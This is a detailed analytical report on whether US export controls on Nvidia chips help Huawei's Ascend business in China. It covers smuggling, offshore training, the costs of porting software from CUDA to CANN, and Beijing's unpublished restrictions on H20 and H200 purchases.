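Some Nvidia chips reach China illegally. Singapore arrested nine people over one scheme, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to ship powerful American chips onward, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also cites a report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smuggling on that scale shows that some buyers will take considerable risks to get Nvidia hardware for training, but it doesn't show how many would.

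Chinese companies use rented chips more openly. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres. Techzine noted that such training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Unlike chips in an unfilled order, this computing power was used, and the timing suggests that the companies partly replaced the missing H20s with Nvidia chips abroad.

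ByteDance's plan in Malaysia is the largest described in any detail. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026) reports that the company was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a cost that could exceed $2.5 billion. Aolani was running only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so most of this was still a plan. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the plan complied with American rules at the time and that Nvidia had no objection.

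The B200 has about the same rated FP8 speed as the B300, so 36,000 B200s would amount to around 82,000 H100-equivalents. That is over 100 times the level at which November's rule on foreign data centres requires a licence. If Washington refuses the licence, ByteDance's next step will be better evidence of whether denying chips helps Huawei than its original plan was. ByteDance could look for other Nvidia chips, buy more from Huawei, or make do with less computing power.

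ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips for research outside China and for its growing business with customers worldwide. A company with those aims might well choose Nvidia even if it could buy freely at home. Renting abroad also suited Beijing, which had told companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas, according to one of the Financial Times' sources.

### The same companies' orders for Ascend

ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025 but planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026. According to TechNode (2025), losing the H20 had left ByteDance short of computing power just as use of its Doubao AI app and cloud service surged. This is some of the best evidence that denial helps Huawei, because it describes a large customer turning to Ascend after losing an Nvidia chip.

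ByteDance also planned to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's H200s in 2026, after 85 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The H200 purchases depended on government approval. The two budgets are probably the closest any Chinese buyer has come to offering a side-by-side comparison, and the Nvidia budget is two and a half times the Ascend budget. They also suggest that ByteDance wanted both, though neither report explains whether it would have cut its Ascend budget if the H200s had arrived.

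The Ascend budget may be inflated as well. At 50,000 yuan per chip, 40 billion yuan would buy 800,000 of the 950PRs, more than the 750,000 Huawei planned to ship to all customers in 2026. But some of the money could be for servers and networking.

Like ByteDance, other private technology companies had resisted buying the 910C in large numbers despite a government campaign for domestic chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). Huawei shipped 812,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so the companies were turning down a product that existed. Their reluctance is stronger evidence against Huawei than any order for Nvidia chips, because they could have pleased Beijing by buying Huawei's.

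Customers' opinion of Huawei's chips improved with the 950PR, which apparently fixed some of the problems that had put them off. ByteDance and Alibaba tested samples from January 2026 and planned to order the chip. The sources told Reuters that customers liked its faster responses and greater compatibility with CUDA, though its raw computing power was only slightly better than the 910C's.

Orders for Huawei's chips surged after DeepSeek released its V4 model, which supports them, in April 2026. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei, as did companies that rent out computing power, Reuters reported. The rental companies earn money on Ascend chips only if customers will pay to use them, so their interest suggests they expected demand. At that point, Nvidia's H200 had not reached China and Beijing was blocking the H20. Huawei's 950PR was also the only Chinese chip that supported FP8.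 The rush therefore shows that Huawei was beating its Chinese rivals, but it is much weaker evidence of how Huawei would fare against Nvidia.

Most of the Ascend orders are for inference. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve its users and has no current plans to train on them. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, so the schedule depends on Huawei's production. The cluster would use more than four times as many chips as ByteDance's planned B200 cluster in Malaysia to provide about the same rated computing power. DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times.

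Chinese companies want Nvidia chips for inference as well as training. They intend to use the RTX Pro 5500 cards they have ordered mainly for inference. Huawei has sold many inference chips, but it has not yet had to compete with a plentiful supply of Nvidia's.

### Other Chinese chips, and buyers outside China

Chinese companies that buy domestic chips do not always choose Huawei's. ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). Analysts expected ByteDance's growing budget to benefit several second-tier Chinese chipmakers (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*). This could be because Huawei is short of chips, or because buyers don't want to depend on one supplier, especially one with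 a rival cloud business.

Alibaba and Baidu can also get chips from their own units, T-Head and Kunlunxin. Yet Alibaba asked for licences to buy 950,000 American chips. The request was probably inflated, but a company satisfied with domestic chips is very unlikely to have made one at all.

The most useful evidence in Huawei's favour would be a buyer that could easily get Nvidia chips, faced no pressure from Beijing, and still chose Ascend. None of the large buyers described so far fits, because all are Chinese companies that Beijing was urging to buy domestic chips. DeepSeek comes closest to an enthusiastic customer, since it gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4. However, it also had few alternatives.

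Foreign customers may provide a cleaner test of demand for Huawei's chips. In November 2026 Huawei and several partners opened the first 950DT cluster, in southern China, for customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost 1 billion yuan, so it probably holds no more than about 14,000 chips. Huawei and its partners needed only their own money to open it, so the test will be whether foreign customers fill it.

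### What buyers pay for similar computing power

Comparing prices can help narrow down what Nvidia's customers are paying for. The table uses the prices reported above and those that Reuters' sources gave in March 2026 for the 950PR and a version with faster memory, presumably the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs twice what Reuters' sources gave for that version.

| Chip | Yuan per chip | Yuan per H100-equivalent | Yuan per trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth |
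|---|---|---|---|
| H20, September 2025 | 70,000–84,000 | 470,000–560,000 | 17,500–21,000 |
| Ascend 950PR, March 2026 | 50,000 | 99,000 | 31,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, March 2026 | 70,000 | 139,000 | 17,500 |
| RTX Pro 5500, October 2026 | 80,000 | over 260,000 | over 57,000 |
| H200, unofficial, October 2026 | over 750,000 | over 750,000 | over 156,000 |

The H20 was very expensive for its arithmetic but cheap for its memory bandwidth, which helps to explain its popularity. By contrast, the RTX Pro 5500 costs at least 2.6 times as much as the 950PR for the same arithmetic and 1.8 times as much for the same bandwidth. Even if the 950PR's price rose by 50%, the largest increase that Reuters found among Chinese chipmakers, the Nvidia card would still cost more on both measures.

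Companies that order Nvidia's card anyway must either be unable to get enough 950PRs or find the card more useful than its rated speed suggests, perhaps because their existing software already runs on it. If Huawei had 950PRs to spare at 50,000 yuan and companies still paid 80,000 for the Nvidia card, the 30,000-yuan difference would be a fair measure of what Nvidia's software is worth to them. While Huawei has a backlog, the difference also reflects the shortage of 950PRs.

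## Judging what it costs to move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's

A company whose software runs on Nvidia chips has to rewrite and retest part of it before it can use Huawei's Ascend chips. Economists call this a switching cost, and a buyer is locked in when the cost is high enough to keep it with its current supplier. For AI chips, the cost includes a one-time expense to port the software and a continuing one if the ported software gets less work out of each chip.

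### Where the cost arises

Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source programming framework, and PyTorch calls a ready-made routine for each operation. Huawei provides an add-on that directs those calls to Ascend chips. Lock-in is weakest for developers who work this way, because an ordinary model may need only small changes.

Most of the work is one level down, in writing the routines, which are called kernels. A new model often contains operations that no existing library covers, so programmers have to write kernels for them. On Ascend, they usually use AscendC, Huawei's version of C++. According to *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), an AscendC programmer must cut the data into tiles, copy each tile into a small buffer on the chip, do the arithmetic and copy the result out again. A mistake in the size or alignment of a tile can produce a wrong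 answer. Writing a fast CUDA kernel takes similar care, but CUDA programmers have far more published examples to learn from.

Large models also need software that divides the work among many chips and moves results between them. The best division depends on the network, so engineers can't simply translate the software. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute faced this problem when it adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro model to a cluster of Huawei 910C chips (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). Before tuning, communication took 52% of the time that the chips spent running kernels. The team rejected a schedule based on one of DeepSeek's. The schedule needed too much memory, and it mainly hid the time spent exchanging data between the model's "experts", which was only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's fast network.

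Debugging tools matter because the worst faults don't stop the program. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes one in Nvidia's serving software, which could handle only models with an internal width of 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the software ran without crashing but produced corrupted answers. Shan and colleagues, who don't work for Nvidia, found and fixed the fault, but Huawei's CANN has fewer outside users to catch such faults.

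The last obstacle to switching is engineers' experience. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007, and Huawei first released CANN in 2018. As a result, far more people know how to fix a slow or broken CUDA program than a CANN one.

### Why it is easier to run a model than to train one

To run a finished model, a chip only has to calculate forwards, from the input to the answer. Training adds a backward calculation to work out how to adjust each parameter. Most forward kernels therefore need a backward counterpart, which can be much harder to make fast. In the Shenzhen team's measurements, V4-Pro's main attention kernel took 0.9 to 4.2 milliseconds per call running forwards and 24 to 33 milliseconds running backwards.

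Training also uses more kinds of kernel than inference, so a port for training has more parts to get right. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers write that most of that model's layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate the answer. The training step that the Shenzhen team profiled used about 100 types of operation and launched kernels more than 200,000 times. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek had already merged many small kernels into larger ones and the training code was not yet tuned.

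Faults are also more disruptive in training than in inference. If a server fails during inference, the operator can send its requests elsewhere. In training, thousands of chips usually have to synchronize at every step, so a single failure can stop the whole run. Small numerical errors can build up over weeks until the model stops improving. A company can also move inference to Huawei one model at a time while keeping everything else on Nvidia.

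### Attempts to train on Ascend

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the problems as unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limitations of CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference.

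The links are hardware, and the instability may have been a hardware problem too, so the failure doesn't measure only the difficulty of leaving CUDA. But Huawei's engineers were present, so DeepSeek probably didn't fail just because its own staff didn't know the chip.

Huawei's researchers had already trained a large model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips with a model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, of 30.0%. MFU is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, though that model had a simpler design. Huawei's team also used simulations to choose a model design that suited Ascend, whereas DeepSeek presumably wanted to use Ascend chips to run a design it had developed on Nvidia hardware.

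Later in 2025, *MindVL*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), presented a Huawei model that handles images as well as text. They built a new training framework for it, partly to change what they called the common perception that Ascend was unsuitable for such work. Zhipu and iFlytek, two Chinese developers outside Huawei, have also announced models trained on Ascend. The Huawei projects are good evidence that the chips can train large models, but Huawei's own researchers have help that few customers can count on.

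The Shenzhen project comes closer to measuring what moving to Huawei's software requires. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the project used 1,000 910C chips. The team did post-training, which adjusts an existing model and normally takes far less computing power than training from scratch. With the public recipe for Ascend, V4-Pro reached 11.67% MFU, the share of the chips' peak computing power put to use. MFU rose to 34.22% after the team reorganised how the chips shared the work and rewrote many of the kernels. A company using the untuned recipe would therefore have needed almost three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

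The team made one routine 8.9 times as fast by merging a long chain of small steps, but sped up the main attention kernels by only 9% to 24%. There is less evidence for the system's stability than for its speed. The stability evidence comes from the smaller V4-Flash model, which the team trained for 800 steps on 128 processors without a failed step. Those processors have 64 gigabytes of memory each and appear to be single dies, so the run probably used 64 packaged 910Cs.

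MFU figures are hard to compare across projects. *TurboGR* (2026) reports MFU ranging from 0.43% for a tiny recommendation model to 39.34% for a much larger one, both trained on the older 910B. Because MFU can differ ninetyfold on the same type of chip, it is weak evidence about CANN unless the models are similar in size and design.

### DeepSeek's support for Ascend in 2026

Shan and colleagues report that only Nvidia's software ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 well from the day they were released. When V4 followed in April 2026, both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran it well from the first day, but AMD's chips produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. TrendForce notes that chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months, and that Cambricon also supported V4 on its first day.

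DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access that Nvidia did not get. V4 still ran well on Nvidia's chips immediately, because the open-source programs that most companies use to serve models already supported those chips well. The launch is good evidence that Huawei can match CUDA on one important model when the developer helps. A company with an unusual model and no such partnership would probably have a harder time.

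Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend, whereas the Financial Times' sources said it had mostly used Nvidia. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a method for spreading a model's experts across many chips, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The report gives the speed-ups for inference, and DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the code. Testing a method on a chip is much less demanding than training a model on it, and readers may have confused the two.

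On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the software components it had earlier released for Nvidia, 龙 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. The most important is for TileLang, an open-source language in which DeepSeek wrote most of the kernels it used to train V4. A programmer describes a calculation in TileLang, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip. DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart, and that the new components come close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. If outside users confirm this, much of the kernel work needed to train a DeepSeek model on Ascend is already done.

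DeepSeek and Huawei have also worked together on a linked system of 128 Ascend 950s. Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, according to the Reuters article *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

V5, DeepSeek's next main model, will be a better test than any of these announcements. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report that cites several industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the main training hardware. This seems to conflict with the report that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on its 160,000-chip cluster in Inner Mongolia, although it could use other chips. DeepSeek originally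 planned to train R2 on Ascend too, so only a completed training run would settle much.

Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's ecosystem is. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call it mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The disagreement may be partly about scope, since Shan and Patel examined software that DeepSeek had just tuned for its own models. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

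### What is making the move cheaper

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025. Outside engineers who find a fault can now trace it and propose a fix, instead of reporting it to Huawei and waiting.

Open-source serving programs further spread the effort of moving to Ascend, because a company that serves a popular model through one of them can use work others have already done. Versions of vLLM, one of the most popular of these programs, run on Ascend. LMSYS (2026), the group behind its rival SGLang, lists NPUs, the class of chip that includes Ascend, among the hardware that runs V4.

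AMD's experience with V4 gives an idea of how fast a determined team can work. AMD raised the model's output on its chips more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly by replacing slow stopgap code with proper kernels. The low starting point makes that gain look more impressive than it was, but by the end AMD's chip beat an H200 in some settings.

AI models can also write kernels, though they have done much worse in AscendC than in CUDA. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested the same models on the same tasks for several kinds of chip. *AscendCraft* (2026) instead had a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it into AscendC in several steps, with worked examples for each type of operation.

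| Test | AI model or method | Correct CUDA kernels | Correct AscendC kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKernelBench, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| MultiKernelBench, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| AscendCraft, January 2026 | Translation in several steps | – | 90.4% |

In the 2025 test, most of the AscendC kernels did not compile. About three quarters of those failures involved calls to functions that don't exist, which suggests the models had seen very little AscendC code. AscendCraft had a much higher success rate, with 47 of 52 kernels correct, but those kernels were fairly standard. Among its kernels for activation functions, which are simple operations, 40% matched the reference version's speed and 80% reached at least four fifths of it.

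Success rates can also overstate the models' ability. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested them on a programming language for AMD chips and found that many answers marked correct just called existing library code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18 operations right, but only six of its kernels did most of their computation in the language being tested. Similar shortcuts on Ascend would fail for the operations that Huawei's libraries lack.

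Newer AI models have overtaken those in the 2025 test, so its 2% result is a poor guide to what is possible now. Researchers have also found better ways to use the models. In August 2026, *Don't Regenerate, Debug* still reported a success rate near zero for a single attempt, but many of the failed kernels compiled and were almost right, so the paper introduced an AI agent to repair them. The Shenzhen team used another agent to speed up 14 kernels that already worked, making them about twice as fast on average. If such tools keep improving, porting will need fewer of the specialists who are now scarce.

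### A break-even example

Suppose a company needs 100 engineers for a year to port its software, at $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. It pays $10,000 for each Ascend 950DT, roughly the price Reuters' sources gave in March 2026. Because Huawei's software is less mature, each chip does 20% less work than an Nvidia chip of the same rated speed. The porting cost and the 20% are illustrative assumptions.

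cost per chip's worth of work = (chip price + porting cost ÷ number of chips) ÷ (1 − efficiency loss)

A 950DT has about half the rated arithmetic speed of an H200, so roughly doubling the result gives the H200 price at which the two options cost the same.

| | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Porting cost per chip | $20,000 | $200 |
| Cost per chip's worth of work | $37,500 | $12,750 |
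| Break-even price of an H200 | about $74,000 | about $25,000 |

If a licensed H200 cost $25,000, as assumed earlier, the larger company would be indifferent between Nvidia and Huawei, while the smaller one would strongly prefer Nvidia. At $107,000, the price sellers in mainland China were asking in October 2026, both would save money by switching to Huawei, provided it had chips to sell them.

For the larger company, efficiency matters far more than the porting bill. Tripling the bill to $60 million would raise its break-even price by only about $1,000, but an efficiency loss of 50% instead of 20% would raise it by $15,000. The chip price also has a large effect. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, the break-even prices would rise to about $99,000 and $50,000. The example leaves out electricity, and it understates Ascend's performance on work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth,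 where a 950DT is much closer to an H200.

A large company can also afford to tune its software properly. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled the output of its chips. For a company with 1,000 chips at $10,000 each, that is like getting another $19 million of hardware, about what the engineers cost in this example. For a company with 100,000 chips, it is worth $1.9 billion. This is a good reason to expect firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek to move first. Smaller companies can then follow at much lower cost if the large ones publish their software.

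### Whether denial is what improves CANN

Supporters of sales see that process as the main danger. A developer who tunes a model for Ascend exposes faults in CANN and may publish kernels that everyone else can use. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to a similar loop, in which leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and Nvidia fixed the problems they found in its software and its next chip designs. Export controls push more work onto Ascend, which could start the same loop for Huawei. Shan and Patel describe DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei as an exchange in which DeepSeek gets computing power it needs but cannot buy, and Huawei gets a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips. Selling Nvidia chips again would not erase the code already written for Ascend or what engineers had learned about CANN.

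Supporters of denial answer that Chinese companies are already porting their software under pressure from the state. The R2 case fits this, because regulators urged DeepSeek to switch. R1 came out three months before Washington restricted the H20, so the pressure may have started while Nvidia could still sell that chip freely, though the published accounts don't give a date. If the porting would happen anyway, selling Nvidia chips would give Chinese developers more computing power without slowing CANN's progress. Huawei's limited output also restricts how many developers can join the loop, because they need Ascend chips.

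Both sides could be partly right. A company that ports its software only to please officials may do the minimum, such as getting one model to run. A company with no other chips has a much stronger reason to make its software as efficient as possible, and that work improves CANN most. We can't separate the two motives in the R2 case, because DeepSeek was under official pressure and short of Nvidia chips in the same year.

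The claim that the change is hard to reverse is stronger for CANN than for the developers who use it. The improvements to CANN will last, but a developer who writes kernels in TileLang can compile them for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and so can go back to Nvidia without much work. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

To judge whether state pressure or the denial of chips drives porting, it would help to compare companies that face similar pressure from Beijing but have different access to Nvidia chips. This would be more useful than checking only whether porting slowed when Washington licensed the H20 again in August 2025, because Beijing was discouraging purchases at about the same time. If firms with large rented Nvidia clusters abroad contribute as much to CANN as firms without them, state pressure would be the better explanation.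 If they contribute little until they lose those rentals, denial of chips would be the better explanation. Washington's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres may create such a test, especially for ByteDance.

CANN's code is now public, so researchers can also count how many changes come from Huawei's own employees and how many from outsiders. If Huawei's employees make nearly all the improvements, outside developers matter less than supporters of chip sales to China believe. Researchers can also look at whether companies that regain access to Nvidia chips maintain their Ascend code. A company that lets the code fall out of date was probably using Ascend only because it had to. If it keeps tuning each new model for both chips, it has either come to value Huawei as a supplier or still expects Beijing to check whether it uses Ascend.

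## Establishing what Beijing lets companies buy

China has never published a general ban on Nvidia's AI chips. Officials mostly tell companies in private what they may buy, and journalists hear about it from people who ask not to be named. Readers can check such a report by looking at something that should have changed if it was true, such as Nvidia's revenue or the number of chips that arrived in China.

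Three agencies matter most. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, rules on individual H200 purchases. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry. Customs officers enforce import decisions at the ports.

### The instruments and how outsiders learn of them

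| Instrument | What officials do | How it usually becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Call in a supplier or buyer and demand an explanation | Company sources, occasionally a public notice |
| Unpublished instruction | Tell companies to avoid, cancel or justify a purchase | Company sources |
| Customs check | Inspect or hold shipments | Traders and company sources |
| Case-by-case approval | Decide on each import separately | Company sources, then deliveries |
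| Procurement list | Name products that public bodies should buy | People who have seen the list |
| Rule for state-funded data centres | Require Chinese chips in projects that use public money | Company sources, then public tenders |
| Subsidy | Lower the running costs of data centres that use Chinese chips | Local governments and company sources |

An unpublished instruction suits Beijing because officials can change it without publicly reversing themselves, and Washington has no document to cite in trade talks. It also makes it hard to tell what the policy allows. A company that hears "avoid this chip unless you need it" may treat the advice as a ban, while a bolder one keeps ordering.

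The procurement list and the subsidies favour Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to its list of approved suppliers for the first time. The list guides purchases by government bodies and state-owned companies, so it matters less to a private firm such as ByteDance.

The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that those chips used more power than Nvidia's. If a Huawei chip and its share of the cooling and networking draw 1.5 kilowatts all year, at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill saves about 2,600 yuan a year. That is 5% of the 50,000 yuan that a 950PR cost in March 2026. The saving would help persuade an undecided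 buyer, but it is a small incentive compared with an order not to buy Nvidia.

### From the H20 to the RTX Pro 6000D

Washington said in July 2025 that it would license the H20 again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to American proposals for chips that report their location, and asked about hidden ways to track the H20 or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. The summons was one of the few steps that Beijing itself announced.

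According to three people who spoke to The Information, the regulator then ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, citing data security. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in late July, but this does not help verify the order, because American licences only started to arrive that month and there was hardly time to ship anything.

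The next quarter is a much better test. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion if the geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune. Actual sales were about $60 million, roughly 1% of that. Kress later said large orders never materialised and blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

Some of the uncertainty still came from Washington, because the Trump administration wanted 15% of the proceeds from these sales but had not published a rule for collecting it. That could have made Nvidia cautious about shipping, but it doesn't explain why Chinese customers who had ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s early in the year stopped ordering.

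In September the regulator told companies to stop testing a weaker product, the RTX Pro 6000D workstation card (also known as the RTX 6000D), and to cancel their existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times' sources said that officials had asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with the Nvidia chips available in China, and had concluded that the Chinese ones were as good or better. That conclusion is a reason to protect China's chip industry and has little to do with concerns about hidden backdoors.

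Neither instruction stopped Nvidia's trade altogether. IDC's figures imply that about 990,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the second half of 2025. Even allowing for old stock and smuggled chips, that is too many for the complete ban reported in headlines. Beijing probably blocked only the products its officials had singled out.

### State-funded data centres and the ports

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on chip shipments at major ports. They first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which US rules allowed Nvidia to sell with or without a licence. The checks then widened to advanced chips smuggled in violation of US rules, so Chinese customs was in effect helping to enforce those rules.

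Reuters reported the most far-reaching restriction in November 2025. According to its sources, Chinese authorities had told new data-centre projects that received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

Reuters found from government tenders that AI data-centre projects had attracted over $100 billion of state funding since 2021, so the rule could affect a large part of the market. How large depends on what counts as state funding. A computing centre half-owned by a city clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a private company that got cheap land or electricity does. The rule also gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a group of customers who could not buy Nvidia chips whatever licences America later granted,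 which a ban on one Nvidia model could not do.

### The H200 in 2026

When Washington allowed H200 exports in January 2026, Beijing's first response was close to a ban. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to admit the chip, and that officials had called in technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. The Information reported an exception for special cases such as university research.

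Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for large internet companies. But on 14 July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s and equivalent chips had shipped under licence to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had a reason to play down sales that many lawmakers disliked, but his agency issues the licences and Nvidia's accounts support his claim.

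That month, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. AsiaOne reported that the total could be fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Huawei has made the most progress in inference, so these terms would let companies buy Nvidia's chips mainly for training, where Chinese chips were weakest.

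Deliveries began in the summer. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times. The planning agency was approving each purchase separately and wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips each off the mainland. Regulators were directing buyers to Hong Kong.

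Hong Kong would struggle to power 600,000 H200s, which would draw 420 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling or networking. Permission to keep the chips in Hong Kong is of little use if companies can neither find enough power for them there nor bring them to the mainland.

By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, one of Reuters' sources said. Two others said around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Small numbers had also entered through intermediaries.

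### How the anonymous reports have held up

| Report | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| August 2025: the regulator suspends purchases of Nvidia chips | H20 sales of about $60 million in a quarter when Nvidia had thought $5 billion possible, but other Nvidia chips kept arriving |
| Mid-January 2026: customs officers must turn H200s away | No H200 revenue from China by late February and only trivial shipments by mid-July |
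| Late January 2026: Beijing approves several hundred thousand H200s | No large deliveries in the next five months |
| July 2026: Beijing will approve fewer than 200,000 | Revenue up to late October that would cover at most about 132,000 at $25,000 each |
| August 2026: two companies receive about 10,000 each | A similar figure from Reuters' source in November, and $2.4 billion of licensed sales |

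Reports of restrictions have been more reliable than reports of approvals, although some exaggerated how many products were covered. One likely reason is that a company can stop buying on the day it gets the order, while an approval may carry conditions that take months to settle, or officials may quietly withdraw it.

Reuters and the Financial Times could have spoken to the same people about the 10,000 chips, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent reports would be. Chinese officials may also want some stories to appear, for instance to show Washington during trade talks that China can do without Nvidia. Company accounts and sworn customs or tender records are much harder to influence in this way.

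One of the few public records, a university procurement result dated 21 October, listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The listing is too small to indicate overall sales volume, but it fits the reported exception for university research.

### Testing the 600,000 chips against Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In the previous quarter, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). These sales therefore totalled less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters.

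| Assumed price of an H200 | Chips that $2.4 billion covers | Most that both quarters cover | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 165,000 | $12 billion |
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 132,000 | $15 billion |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 | $18 billion |

Nvidia could have sold all 600,000 chips only at an average price under $5,500, less than half the price of the far weaker RTX Pro 5500. The university paid the equivalent of about $62,000 per card, but that includes any reseller markup. If Nvidia charged more than $30,000, its revenue would account for even fewer chips.

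The simplest explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of them. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, not when they reach a warehouse near the customer. Tom's Hardware reports that in August Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia's $32 billion inventory is large enough to include that many. At an assumed production cost of $8,000 each, they would account for $4 billion of it.

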